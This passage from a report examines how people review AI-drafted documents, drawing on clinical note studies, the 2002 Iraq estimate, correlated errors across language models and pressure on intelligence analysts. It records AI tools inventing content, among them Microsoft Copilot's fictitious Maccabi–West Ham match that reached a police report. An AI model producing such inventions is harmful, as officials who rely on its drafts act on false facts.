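Hospitals have a process for producing clinical notes that resembles the review chain. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes from two American health systems. Physicians dictated the notes, software turned the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists edited the text, and the physicians then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

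| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 63.6 percent |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7 percent |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 7.8 percent |

Two readers, a transcriptionist and then a physician, removed more than 95 percent of the errors that mattered, which is the best result for human checking in any of these fields. The transcriptionists removed about nine in ten, and the physicians' review cut the remainder by about half. The errors that reached the physicians were presumably harder to catch, so their lower rate doesn't mean they were worse at checking.

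Several conditions helped. The software averaged about 38 mistakes of all kinds per note, so its text was obviously unfinished. Many mistakes were absurd, such as "cereal" for "serial" in the name of a procedure, or "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said to follow up in three to five days. Each sentence also had a correct version, which was what the physician who signed the note had dictated. The physician was in much the same position as an analyst who writes the Karsovia paper herself and has a model polish it.

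In one case, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, so the instruction in the signed note was to take the drug every four hours. The sentence was still fluent and medically plausible. Missing words made up 35 percent of all errors in the software's text and 41 percent in the signed notes. The increase is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if omissions are harder to notice than other errors.

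Newer tools transcribe a whole consultation and use a language model to write the note, so the software also selects what to include. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of such tools and their components. The reported rates suggest that about 1.5 percent of sentences in the notes contained something invented, and that the notes wrongly left out about 3.5 percent of sentences in the transcripts. Assessors judged that 44 percent of the inventions and 17 percent of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

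Multiplying these figures gives about 0.65 serious inventions per hundred sentences of the note and about 0.58 serious omissions per hundred sentences of the transcript. A transcript is normally much longer than the note, so a consultation probably produces more serious omissions than serious inventions. Simulations in the review showed that consequential errors remained even under controlled conditions, and that omissions may be especially hard to find.

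However, when researchers compared the tools directly with clinicians, the tools left out less but invented more. If models behaved similarly with intelligence reports, their drafts would contain fewer omissions, which reviewers can't see, and more inventions, which a supervisor can find by opening the cited source. That would be an improvement if reviewers checked the drafts carefully, but it would make things worse if they were hurried. The finding may not apply to intelligence reports, though, because a doctor's note draws on one conversation, while the Karsovia paper draws on forty reports that partly contradict each other. Different tools also chose quite different content, and only 36 percent of their statements about the same consultation were consistent, so a doctor who sees one tool's draft can't tell what another would have included.

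Doctors also review machine-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7 percent of the model's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. In three early live trials, doctors used between 12 and 20 percent of the drafts. In one of these trials, they used only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that nearly all drafts in real-world pilots needed editing before anyone sent them.

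These figures are evidence that busy professionals don't always approve what a machine gives them. They don't show that the doctors caught the dangerous drafts, because a doctor may discard a reply for being too long or too cheerful. In one trial, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and in the examples, they kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. The analyst with the Karsovia draft has a much stronger reason than a doctor to keep a draft she dislikes, because she would have to start again with the forty reports, while a doctor can type three lines of her own.

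### Judging with the machine's answer in view

Checking a judgment such as "unlikely" in a draft is more like checking a diagnosis than a transcript, because the reviewer has no recording to compare it with. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on doctors who make diagnoses with AI. The best-known warning comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who had 27 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. In a separate eye-tracking study, readers also did worse when the AI missed a cancer, even though it was still on the image for them to find, just as a report that a draft overlooks is still among the sources. A further trial found that wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in how such models work.

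These studies are small or simulated, and the largest trial in the review suggests the opposite. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0, correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Because cancer is rare in screening, this is good evidence that people can work well with a machine when looking for something that seldom appears. But the radiologists had the whole image in front of them, and follow-up tests could settle most suspicions, whereas no such test exists for the Karsovian president's intentions.

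In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent.

This trial suggests that people can fail to benefit when a machine is right, whereas most of the worry about review concerns people who accept a machine's errors. If a model's first estimate for Karsovia were better than the analyst's, her corrections might make the paper worse. She would still need to understand the estimate to defend it, so this isn't an argument for leaving her out. But an agency can't count every change a reviewer makes as a caught error. The trial used written cases with known answers, and Sánchez found no other randomised trial of this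 kind, so it would be rash to rely on it heavily.

The review also reports some evidence for Elish's concern about lost skill. After doctors began routinely using AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared the periods before and after AI arrived, without random assignment, so something else may also have changed.

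### When the drafts come faster

Like intelligence analysts, financial analysts write reports containing forecasts that others can later check. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied nearly 47,000 pairs of reports and companies from January 2022 to October 2024. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform. The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other suppliers, before and after that date.

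After the change, the relative accuracy of the forecasts declined, though a supervisor or an agency head looking at the FactSet reports would probably have called the change a success. The reports used 26 percent more distinct sources, covered 24 percent more topics, applied 21 percent more methods of analysis and were more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. The decline in accuracy was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day, and it was weak or absent among analysts with lighter demands.

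The researchers then trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same information. Its accuracy did not fall, even where the overloaded analysts did worse. This suggests that the information in the reports was good enough but the analysts lacked the attention to sort it. The reports contained more conflicting signals than before, and forecasts tended to be worse where signals conflicted.

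An important weakness of the study is that the researchers couldn't see who used the assistant and inferred exposure to it from citations of FactSet. Some analysts in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. The assistant also did more than draft text, so the study can't isolate the checking of drafts from the rest of the work done with it. Still, the analysts were professionals doing their real jobs, and their reputations depended partly on the forecasts.

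In the German experiment, by contrast, AI helped people who were short of time. The results may differ because the tools did different jobs. The German participants had one subject and a fixed set of 50 articles, and the tool helped them find the useful third. The FactSet assistant let analysts put more material into each report, and the busiest analysts then had more to reconcile. Pfaff warned that analysts under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept AI text uncritically. The financial evidence is consistent with the concern about workload, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted text uncritically.

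### What carries over to an intelligence paper

The results look less contradictory once the studies are arranged by how easily a checker could discover a mistake.

| Work | Does the error show? | When does the truth come out? | How common is what the checker must find? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Often, as nonsense | At once, if the physician remembers the dictation | About 38 errors in each raw note | Checking removed over 95 percent of significant errors |
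| AI-written clinical notes (O'Kane and colleagues) | Inventions do, omissions don't | Perhaps at a later appointment | A few sentences in a hundred | Serious errors survived review |
| Aircraft identification (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes, against a guide | Immediately in practice rounds | Half the advice was wrong | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |
| Breast screening (Sánchez) | Usually, on the image | After further tests, or between screening rounds | About 6 cancers per 1,000 women | More cancers found with less reading |
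| Company forecasts (Xue and colleagues) | Seldom | When the company reports its earnings | Not measured | Overloaded analysts became less accurate |
| The Karsovia paper | Only some errors | In April, and then only partly | Unknown | Nobody has measured it |

Checking worked best where people could compare the output with something definite, such as a recording or a guide. Some intelligence review allows this kind of comparison. For example, a supervisor who opens the human source's report can correct a draft that has changed "has put off" to "has ruled out". The medical evidence suggests that she would catch most such changes if she had time to look. It is much less reassuring about the fuel report, and about a likelihood that is slightly wrong but well argued.

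Financial analysts and intelligence analysts differ most in the feedback they get. A financial analyst learns within months how far off a forecast was, and the busy ones still got worse. If an intelligence analyst judges a Karsovian missile test in February "unlikely" and it happens, she learns that something with a 20 to 45 percent chance occurred, which doesn't prove she made a mistake. If it doesn't happen, she learns even less, because a badly reasoned "unlikely" would also have looked right. Neither she nor her supervisor can easily find out from experience that they have begun to trust the drafts too much.

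The rarity of errors is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. The cadets received wrong advice in about half of their rounds, and about half of the analysts' pictures were fake, so both groups had reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate model may therefore make reviewers less likely to catch each remaining mistake.

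A lower catch rate could still leave the reader better off. Suppose 20 drafts in a hundred contain a serious error, and the supervisor catches 15 and misses five. With a better model, only four drafts contain the error, but the supervisor has become used to good work and catches just one. Her catch rate has dropped from 75 to 25 percent, yet three errors reach the adviser instead of five. An agency would think review had collapsed if it tracked only the catch rate, and would think review was working well if it tracked only the number of missed errors.

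Most of the experiments used older models, so they don't show how steep that drop would be with the models of late 2026. The diagnosis trial and most of the live message pilots used GPT-4, and the dictated notes predate language models of this kind. The error rates in these experiments are probably higher than those of current tools. The reviewers' behaviour may have changed too. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found in January that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgment.

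A realistic test would need errors as rare as those in real drafts, and it would have to last long enough for reviewers to relax. If a supervisor reads eight drafts a week and one in fifty leaves out an important report, she sees such a draft about once every six weeks. An experiment that lasts an afternoon and puts an error in every second draft measures how well she can check when she has good reason to be suspicious. She may check differently after reading forty sound drafts in a row.

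## Coordination between agencies and recorded dissent

If the supervisor misses the report of underground fuel, missile engineers at another agency may still raise it during coordination. They have their own files on the Karsovian test site, and they don't work for anyone who has approved the draft.

### How agencies coordinate a national estimate

American agencies coordinate most thoroughly when they write a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of a major question. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts who work for the Director of National Intelligence, runs the process. The steps below come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, which describes the process as it was in about 2008, so some details may have changed.

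1. A senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee asks for an estimate, or the Council proposes one. The Director authorises it.
2. A national intelligence officer, the Council's senior expert on the subject, writes terms of reference with the key questions, the drafting duties and a schedule. The agencies comment on them.
3. The officer chooses a lead drafter, who may come from an agency or from outside government. The Council usually reviews the draft before the agencies see it.
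4. Experts at each agency read the draft and prepare comments.
5. Representatives of the agencies meet to go through the text.
6. The CIA's clandestine service checks the human sources, to remove any that look unreliable.
7. The agencies' experts review a final draft, and the Council often adds a summary of outside experts' opinions.
8. The National Intelligence Board, made up of senior representatives of the agencies and chaired by the Director, approves the estimate.

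The agencies' representatives mostly deal with disputes over wording when they meet. The drafter may accept a proposed change, argue against it or offer a different phrase. If they still can't agree, the objecting agency can ask for a dissent, which may be a footnote, a sentence in the text or a separate statement.

An older CIA paper, declassified in 2011, lists the right of any member agency to dissent from any part of an estimate. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010), the Council includes alternative views when it considers them appropriate, and the conclusions are the Director's official position, so the agencies can't outvote the Director. ICD 203 does, however, require significant differences between agencies to be "brought to the attention of customers".

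### The aluminium tubes

In 2002 Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes could have been for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or for ordinary artillery rockets. That September, with a vote on war approaching, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the agencies finished it in three weeks.

The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) attributes the main nuclear judgment to "most agencies". They believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and that its attempts to buy the tubes and other equipment were "compelling evidence" of this. Three organisations recorded disagreements.

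| Who dissented | What they disputed | What they accepted | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | The tubes were probably not part of the nuclear programme | Iraq had restarted the programme | In parentheses after the majority's view, in the key judgments |
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | The evidence for a comprehensive programme was inadequate, and the tubes were far more likely to be for another use, probably rockets | Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort | In a statement after the key judgments, and in an annex on page 84 |
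| Air Force intelligence director | Iraq's new drones were not mainly for chemical or biological attack | They could be used that way | In one bullet point of the key judgments |

The estimate recorded disagreement fairly well. George Tenet, who led the CIA and the wider intelligence community, defended it in a CIA (2003) statement, saying, "We encourage dissent and reflect it in alternative views." An Energy Department analyst later told Senate investigators that the estimate was fair because it included the department's position on the tubes. But the dissents did little to weaken the judgment that a nuclear programme had been revived, and inspectors found no such programme after the invasion.

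Part of the trouble was that Energy disputed the evidence but not the conclusion. Its technical experts knew centrifuges well, and INR explicitly relied on their assessment of the tubes, but a reader who simply counted agencies would still have put Energy with the majority. Officials did the same after the war. According to The New York Times, they pointed out that the intelligence agencies, including Energy, had largely agreed that the programme was under way again. A presidential commission later criticised vague wording of this kind because it could hide cases in which the dissenting agency knew more than the majority.

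The placement of INR's dissent also mattered. INR called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious" on page 84, sixty pages after the passage about Niger. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* quotes an INR weapons analyst who thought the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgments adequately. This particularly worried him because many readers read only the key judgments.

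The public saw even less. About a week before the vote in Congress, the CIA released an unclassified version, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found "striking differences" between the two versions. Former CIA analyst Curlee (2026) points out in *What They Want to Hear* that the public version included the claim about the tubes, while the dissents stayed classified. Tenet replied that the administration had received the alternative views. That may be true, but it did not help anyone who had only the public version.

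Dissent can't correct an error that every agency shares, and none of the printed dissents challenged the basic claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Two CIA analysts told the Senate committee that they would have preferred "we assess" or "we judge" before that statement, which would have made it more accurate but would not have corrected the mistake.

Because of the haste, at least one dissent also went unrecorded. An INR analyst disagreed with the judgment about the drones but didn't join the Air Force's objection. He called this "probably an example of the speed of the process". The committee nevertheless concluded that more time would have fixed only minor inaccuracies. The agencies could work so fast partly because they had copied much of the text from papers they had already coordinated. A CIA analyst recalled that "we couldn't argue with what was said" because his own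 office had written it before.

A model that drafts from an agency's past papers would do this kind of copying by default. The CIA analyst noticed where passages had been joined because the 2002 text "didn't flow very well". A model would join them more smoothly, so a reader might not realise that a sentence about Karsovia's fuel supply was four years old.

### Disputing words that nobody chose

A senior INR analyst told the committee that even a two-day meeting left too little time to understand the thinking behind the drafting agency's wording. Coordination works partly by bringing out that thinking. If a model generated the wording, the agency's representative at the meeting may not be able to explain the reasons for it.

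Suppose the Karsovia draft mentions "no sustained preparations" at the test site, and an engineer from another agency asks why the word "sustained" is there. An analyst who wrote the phrase could explain that two fuel trucks arrived in October and left the same afternoon. The engineer might then ask where the trucks went, which would lead them to discuss the underground tank. An analyst who took the phrase from a model may not remember any trucks. She can offer to delete "sustained", which seems harmless, but the sentence would then be false and the discussion would end before they got to the fuel.

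She could ask the model during the meeting, and it might find the report about the trucks. But she would have to check its explanation against the sources, and it would be awkward to keep a dozen people waiting when they have come across town to finish the text.

Models may also write the comments that agencies send on a draft. No public study seems to have measured how this affects coordination, so the rest of this paragraph is reasoning, not evidence. When a three-person office sends six comments, each has taken somebody about an hour, and the drafter can assume that somebody cares about it. If a model can write sixty comments in a few minutes, the drafter learns very little from their number. She has to find out which ones the office would defend in a meeting, and she may run out of time before she reaches an important one.

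A model could also help an office review drafts by comparing them with everything the office has published and listing the contradictions overnight. The INR analyst who never joined the objection about the drones might have done so if something had flagged the conflict in time. Small offices that can't spare anyone for a two-day meeting would gain the most. But the resulting comment is useful only if a person in that office reads it and decides to take responsibility for it.

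### Compromises that cost nothing

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a Karsovian test this winter at 30 percent and the engineers put it at 60. On the official scale, she would write "unlikely" and they would write "likely". Someone asks a model for language that both can accept, and it drafts a sentence saying that Karsovia "retains the option to resume testing this winter, although political considerations currently favour restraint". Both agencies can sign this, but the adviser learns almost nothing from it and has no reason to suspect that they are thirty percentage points apart.

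Officials were writing sentences like this long before language models existed, but they used to have to argue over the wording, and in doing so they often discovered why they disagreed. Here, they disagree because the engineers know about the underground tank. A model can offer ten acceptable sentences in a minute, so the two sides can agree on one without discovering that reason.

A compromise estimate of 45 percent would be no better, because neither agency believes it and it sits on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even". The right estimate is probably close to the engineers' if the tank exists and is full; otherwise the analyst's is better. An adviser who sees both numbers and why they differ can ask someone to check the tank.

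ICD 203's likelihood scale gives some protection against vague wording, because a drafter who has to use one of its seven bands can't substitute a phrase like "retains the option". But the pressure to agree is strong. In ODNI's 2022 survey of analytic objectivity, respondents who were less than satisfied with the President's Daily Brief named the main obstacle to good standards. The most common choice among the listed obstacles, at 24 percent, was pressure to reach consensus, including by distorting or suppressing alternatives and dissent. They were describing pressure from human editors and managers, and a tool that makes consensus easier to reach will not obviously reduce it.

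### How many independent judgments are there?

Readers feel more confident when five agencies agree than when one agency is sure. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the agencies would make the same mistakes.

The standard calculation treats each agency's estimate as the truth plus an error. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the variance of the average of n estimates (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is one nth of the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of errors has a correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group is then only as good as a smaller number of independent estimates:

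effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r is 0, five agencies count as five. At 0.2 they count as about 2.8, and at 0.6 as about 1.5. Adding more agencies soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. With r at 0.6, the seventeen agencies that the Council on Foreign Relations lists as possible participants would count as about 1.6.

The formula is a simplification, because agencies argue with each other instead of just averaging their estimates, and some know far more than others about a given question. Nobody knows the value of r for them either. It was certainly not zero in 2002, when the agencies relied on many of the same sources and made the same mistake about chemical weapons without using a model. The question is whether using models would raise it.

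*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two large sets of test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71, along with 20 models' assessments of résumés, and found that models often gave the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more closely correlated errors, so better models alone may not solve the problem. They will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to detect.

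*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions a correct answer was outvoted.

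Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared a GPT model with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when a GPT and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons, with only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a paper cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), gives its result in its title. If it counts effective votes in the same way as the formula above, the correlation between those nine models would be about 0.44.

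None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula for five intelligence agencies. How often two models pick the same wrong option depends partly on how plausible that option looks, and an exam question has one right answer that somebody already knows. These studies also compared different models. Five agencies using the same model would presumably share more errors, although giving it different secret reports and asking it different questions would make their errors less similar. The shared errors would probably be worst in framing. For example, if the model's drafts tend to omit the possibility that a satellite launch is a substitute for a missile test, they will tend to omit it at all five agencies.

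A reader should weigh a lone dissent differently when the agencies in the majority used the same model. Suppose four agencies used one model and judge a Karsovian test "unlikely", while a fifth worked without it and disagrees. If the four agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.6, their judgments count as about 1.4 independent ones. The adviser sees four against one, but the evidence is closer to 1.4 against one, assuming that the fifth agency is as reliable as the others and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The number of agencies in agreement was a poor guide in 2002 and would be a worse one here. ICD 505's planned registry of models could help officials find out when several agencies rely on the same one, but the adviser would need that information beside the judgment.

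### Who may dissent from a model's draft

In a national estimate, the right to dissent belongs to agencies. The Assistant Secretary who headed INR dissented on the tubes, and the Air Force's intelligence director dissented on the drones. An individual analyst can persuade her agency to object to someone else's draft, but she can't add a dissenting footnote herself.

If another agency's model drafts the Karsovia estimate, the existing rules work reasonably well. The engineers object to the text, whoever or whatever wrote it, and their agency decides whether to press the objection. The case is harder when an analyst's own agency uses the model. ICD 505 protects her ability to reject the model's findings, but doesn't appear to require anyone to record that she did. If she changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely", that is only an edit, and if her manager changes it back, the finished paper will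 show no sign of her doubt.

This was already true of arguments between analysts and managers, most of which don't deserve a footnote. But the analyst used to write the judgment, so a manager who changed it was overruling its author, and both of them knew it. Now that a model writes the first draft, the manager can say that he is keeping the original text and that the analyst wants to depart from it. The burden of proof has moved to her simply because the model's draft came first.

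An agency could log every case in which an analyst rejects a model's likelihood estimate and someone restores it. The log would be short, and a reviewer could read it before the paper went out. The adviser would need to see only the disagreements that remained after review, each described in a sentence the adviser could use, such as "The analyst responsible for Karsovia puts the chance higher, because she gives less weight to the human source."

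In the reverse case, the analyst and her reviewers all settle on "unlikely", but the agency's model answers "roughly even chance" in three of ten runs on the same question. Should the paper record the model as dissenting?

Using a system built to look for the opposite case has some merit. In 2002 no agency recorded a written dissent from the claim about chemical weapons, and such a system might have produced one. A model also has no career that an unwelcome answer could damage.

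If three of a model's ten runs disagree with the rest, their answer shouldn't count as a dissent. When INR dissented, its officials put the bureau's reputation behind a view they could defend, and a reader could ask them about it. No official has taken responsibility for the model's three runs in this way. Someone who wanted a different answer could also change the question slightly and run it again until seven of the ten runs gave it. And the runs are hardly independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs count as about 1.1 independent judgments.

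The contrary runs are better used to prompt an analyst to re-examine the judgment. If she finds the model's argument convincing, she can include it in the paper as an alternative or change her own estimate. A person then holds the view, and the agency can print it as a dissent if she or her office loses the argument. If no reader finds the model's argument convincing, the adviser doesn't need to be told about it, but the agency should keep a record in case the model turns out to have been right.

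### The ombudsman

Under ODNI's standards directive, an analyst who thinks her agency has suppressed or distorted a judgment can go to ODNI's ombudsman. She can do so once the agency's own procedures have failed, or sooner if she believes they won't keep her complaint confidential. The ombudsman can counsel her, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry. The ombudsman reports to one of the Director of National Intelligence's deputies but is supposed to operate independently and hold no other post at ODNI. The CIA has its own ombudsman. The CIA Director appoints that person from current or former senior officers under the U.S. Code section *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*.

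The best documented case comes from the 2020 election. Zulauf (2021) described it in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* after serving as the intelligence community's ombudsman. Analysts working on Russian and Chinese interference believed that officials were distorting their conclusions. All those who spoke to Zulauf had first gone to their managers, almost all without success. Ombudsmen at three agencies then brought the matter to him. His inquiry led to ODNI's leadership, and he and his deputy told John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, that he and other leaders had broken the law and the community's own directives.

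Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket, but he didn't need it because Ratcliffe let the report go out unchanged. Ratcliffe also found support in it for his own view. According to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*, the inquiry found that some analysts had let their views of the administration affect their work on China. Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote his own letter disagreeing with the majority judgment of the community he led.

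The ombudsman's office worked in this episode because the official it criticised allowed it to. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator" and wants Congress to give the ombudsman direct access to the oversight committees. Analysts also have to know that the office exists. In the 2022 survey, 63 percent of respondents knew what their own agency's ombudsman did, and 59 percent knew about the community's.

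A complaint about a model's draft would probably fall within the ombudsman's remit, which covers politicisation as well as bias and other problems in applying the standards. An analyst could complain, for example, that her manager kept restoring the model's "very unlikely" against her advice. A complaint would be a slow remedy for a paper due the next morning, but ODNI's ombudsman also sets the rules for tracking and categorising complaints, which could prove more useful. If five desks complained that the model's drafts left out the same alternative, that would point to a fault in the model that no single desk could see.

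### When objecting costs more

All of this assumes that people will object, but a good deal of evidence since 2025 suggests that American analysts have become more reluctant to do so.

The central case began early in 2025, when the administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether the Venezuelan government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States. A yes would have supported using an eighteenth-century law on enemy aliens. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, writes that the Council concluded the government was not directing the gang, and that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the Council's acting chair to "rethink". The acting chair didn't change the finding, and Gabbard removed him. Council members serve at the Director's pleasure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National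 Intelligence Council (NIC)*, so the officials who manage coordinated estimates have less protection than most of the analysts who contribute to them.

In August 2025 Gabbard also revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, and an intelligence officer can't work without one. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, said there was "absolutely evidence that analysts are hesitant to write" on controversial topics. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026) also quotes him as saying, of the official survey for 2025, that the workforce had begun to feel "very real political pressure".

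Himes opposes the administration and Curlee's essay is openly hostile to it, but surveys inside the agencies seem consistent with their accounts. *Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quotes reporting in The Atlantic that many more CIA employees now say in their ombudsman's annual survey that political influence is undermining objectivity. The results are not public, and it is unclear how many people responded. In the 2022 survey of the whole intelligence community, 18 percent of respondents said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the previous year. Without a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026, outsiders cannot tell how large the change has been.

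The administration replies that it is removing political bias that was already there. Gabbard gave "politicization or weaponization of intelligence" as the reason for revoking the clearances. When Ratcliffe, by then CIA Director, withdrew or revised the 19 products in February, he said there was "absolutely no room for bias in our work", according to the CIA. The argument has some basis, since Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 election assessment found real faults, as Curlee accepts, and the 2020 inquiry criticised analysts as well as officials. Political pressure also existed before 2025. The Intercept (2024) describes a 2015 survey at US Central Command, under President Obama, in which more than 65 percent of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted.

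An agency can correct a biased paper without dismissing the people who wrote it. Even if all the administration's complaints were justified, an analyst deciding whether to object would notice that the acting chair lost his job over a conclusion the White House disliked. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* similarly argues that the retraction of the 19 products may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

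Fear reduces the effective number of judgments, much as a shared model does. Suppose senior officials have publicly insisted that Karsovia will keep its word about testing. If analysts at five agencies each slightly lower their estimate of the chance that it will break its word, to avoid trouble, they all err in the same direction, and r rises even if no two agencies share a tool. The adviser sees five agencies in agreement and becomes more confident.

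Models make it easier to give in to pressure for a more convenient judgment. Until recently, a manager who wanted one needed an analyst willing to write it, or had to write it himself. Curlee describes a general in Baghdad in 2005 who sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, an hour before he was due to speak to the President. With a model, he could have asked for a version that emphasised progress and received one that was fully argued and properly cited. The analyst who would once have had to refuse may not know about the request. The other agencies could still object during coordination if they weren't afraid to.

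Keeping prompts would help, because the agency would then have a record of any request for a more optimistic draft. But the same records would show which analyst rejected the model's "very unlikely" and argued for a higher probability. The CIA has just withdrawn papers up to eleven years old, and an analyst who knows that may prefer not to have her objection recorded. Before an agency starts logging who disagreed with the model, it would have to decide who can read the log and for how long.

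## A British police intelligence report that carried an AI error

No national intelligence agency appears to have published a post-mortem on a judgment that an AI model helped to draft. The best-documented similar failure comes from West Midlands Police, the British force that covers Birmingham. In October 2025 it gave local officials a written report on the risks of an upcoming football match. Among other errors, the report cited an earlier match that never took place, and that error came from Microsoft Copilot, a commercial AI assistant. Inspectors, MPs and the police misconduct watchdog have since questioned or investigated the people involved, so outsiders can trace the error most of the way from the original search to Parliament.

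Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group, in which officials, police, event organisers and others advise on public safety at an event. Within the police, a gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander ran the planning, and bronze commanders handled particular parts of the operation, such as intelligence.

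### From a search to a ban

According to a letter from the force that UK Parliament has published, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and the silver commander received the result by email. The force's football officer also searched Google. Copilot's answer was a fictitious match against West Ham United, a London club, in November 2023.

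At that stage the police still intended to let Maccabi's supporters attend. They changed their position after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had policed serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, could not establish what the Dutch had said. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that nobody recorded the call, and that the British officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them.

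The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Cooke found the briefing essentially accurate, apart from a colleague's mistake about burning flags. Two days later the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the Amsterdam disorder. Some of the letter's information came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who oversee the Home Office.

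On 16 October the police gave another oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, and the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The Prime Minister called this "the wrong decision". Amid the criticism, the chair asked the police for a written report on their intelligence so that the group could give the matter a "wholly fresh consideration" on 24 October. The silver commander wrote the report and included the West Ham match in it.

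The fictitious match did not cause the original decision, because the group gave its advice eight days before it received the report. But the report may have helped keep the ban in place. In August 2026 the misconduct watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, wrote that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. That could be true of the later review of the decision, but not of the original decision.

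### What the report got wrong

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| What the report claimed | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
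| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Between 500 and 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
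| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
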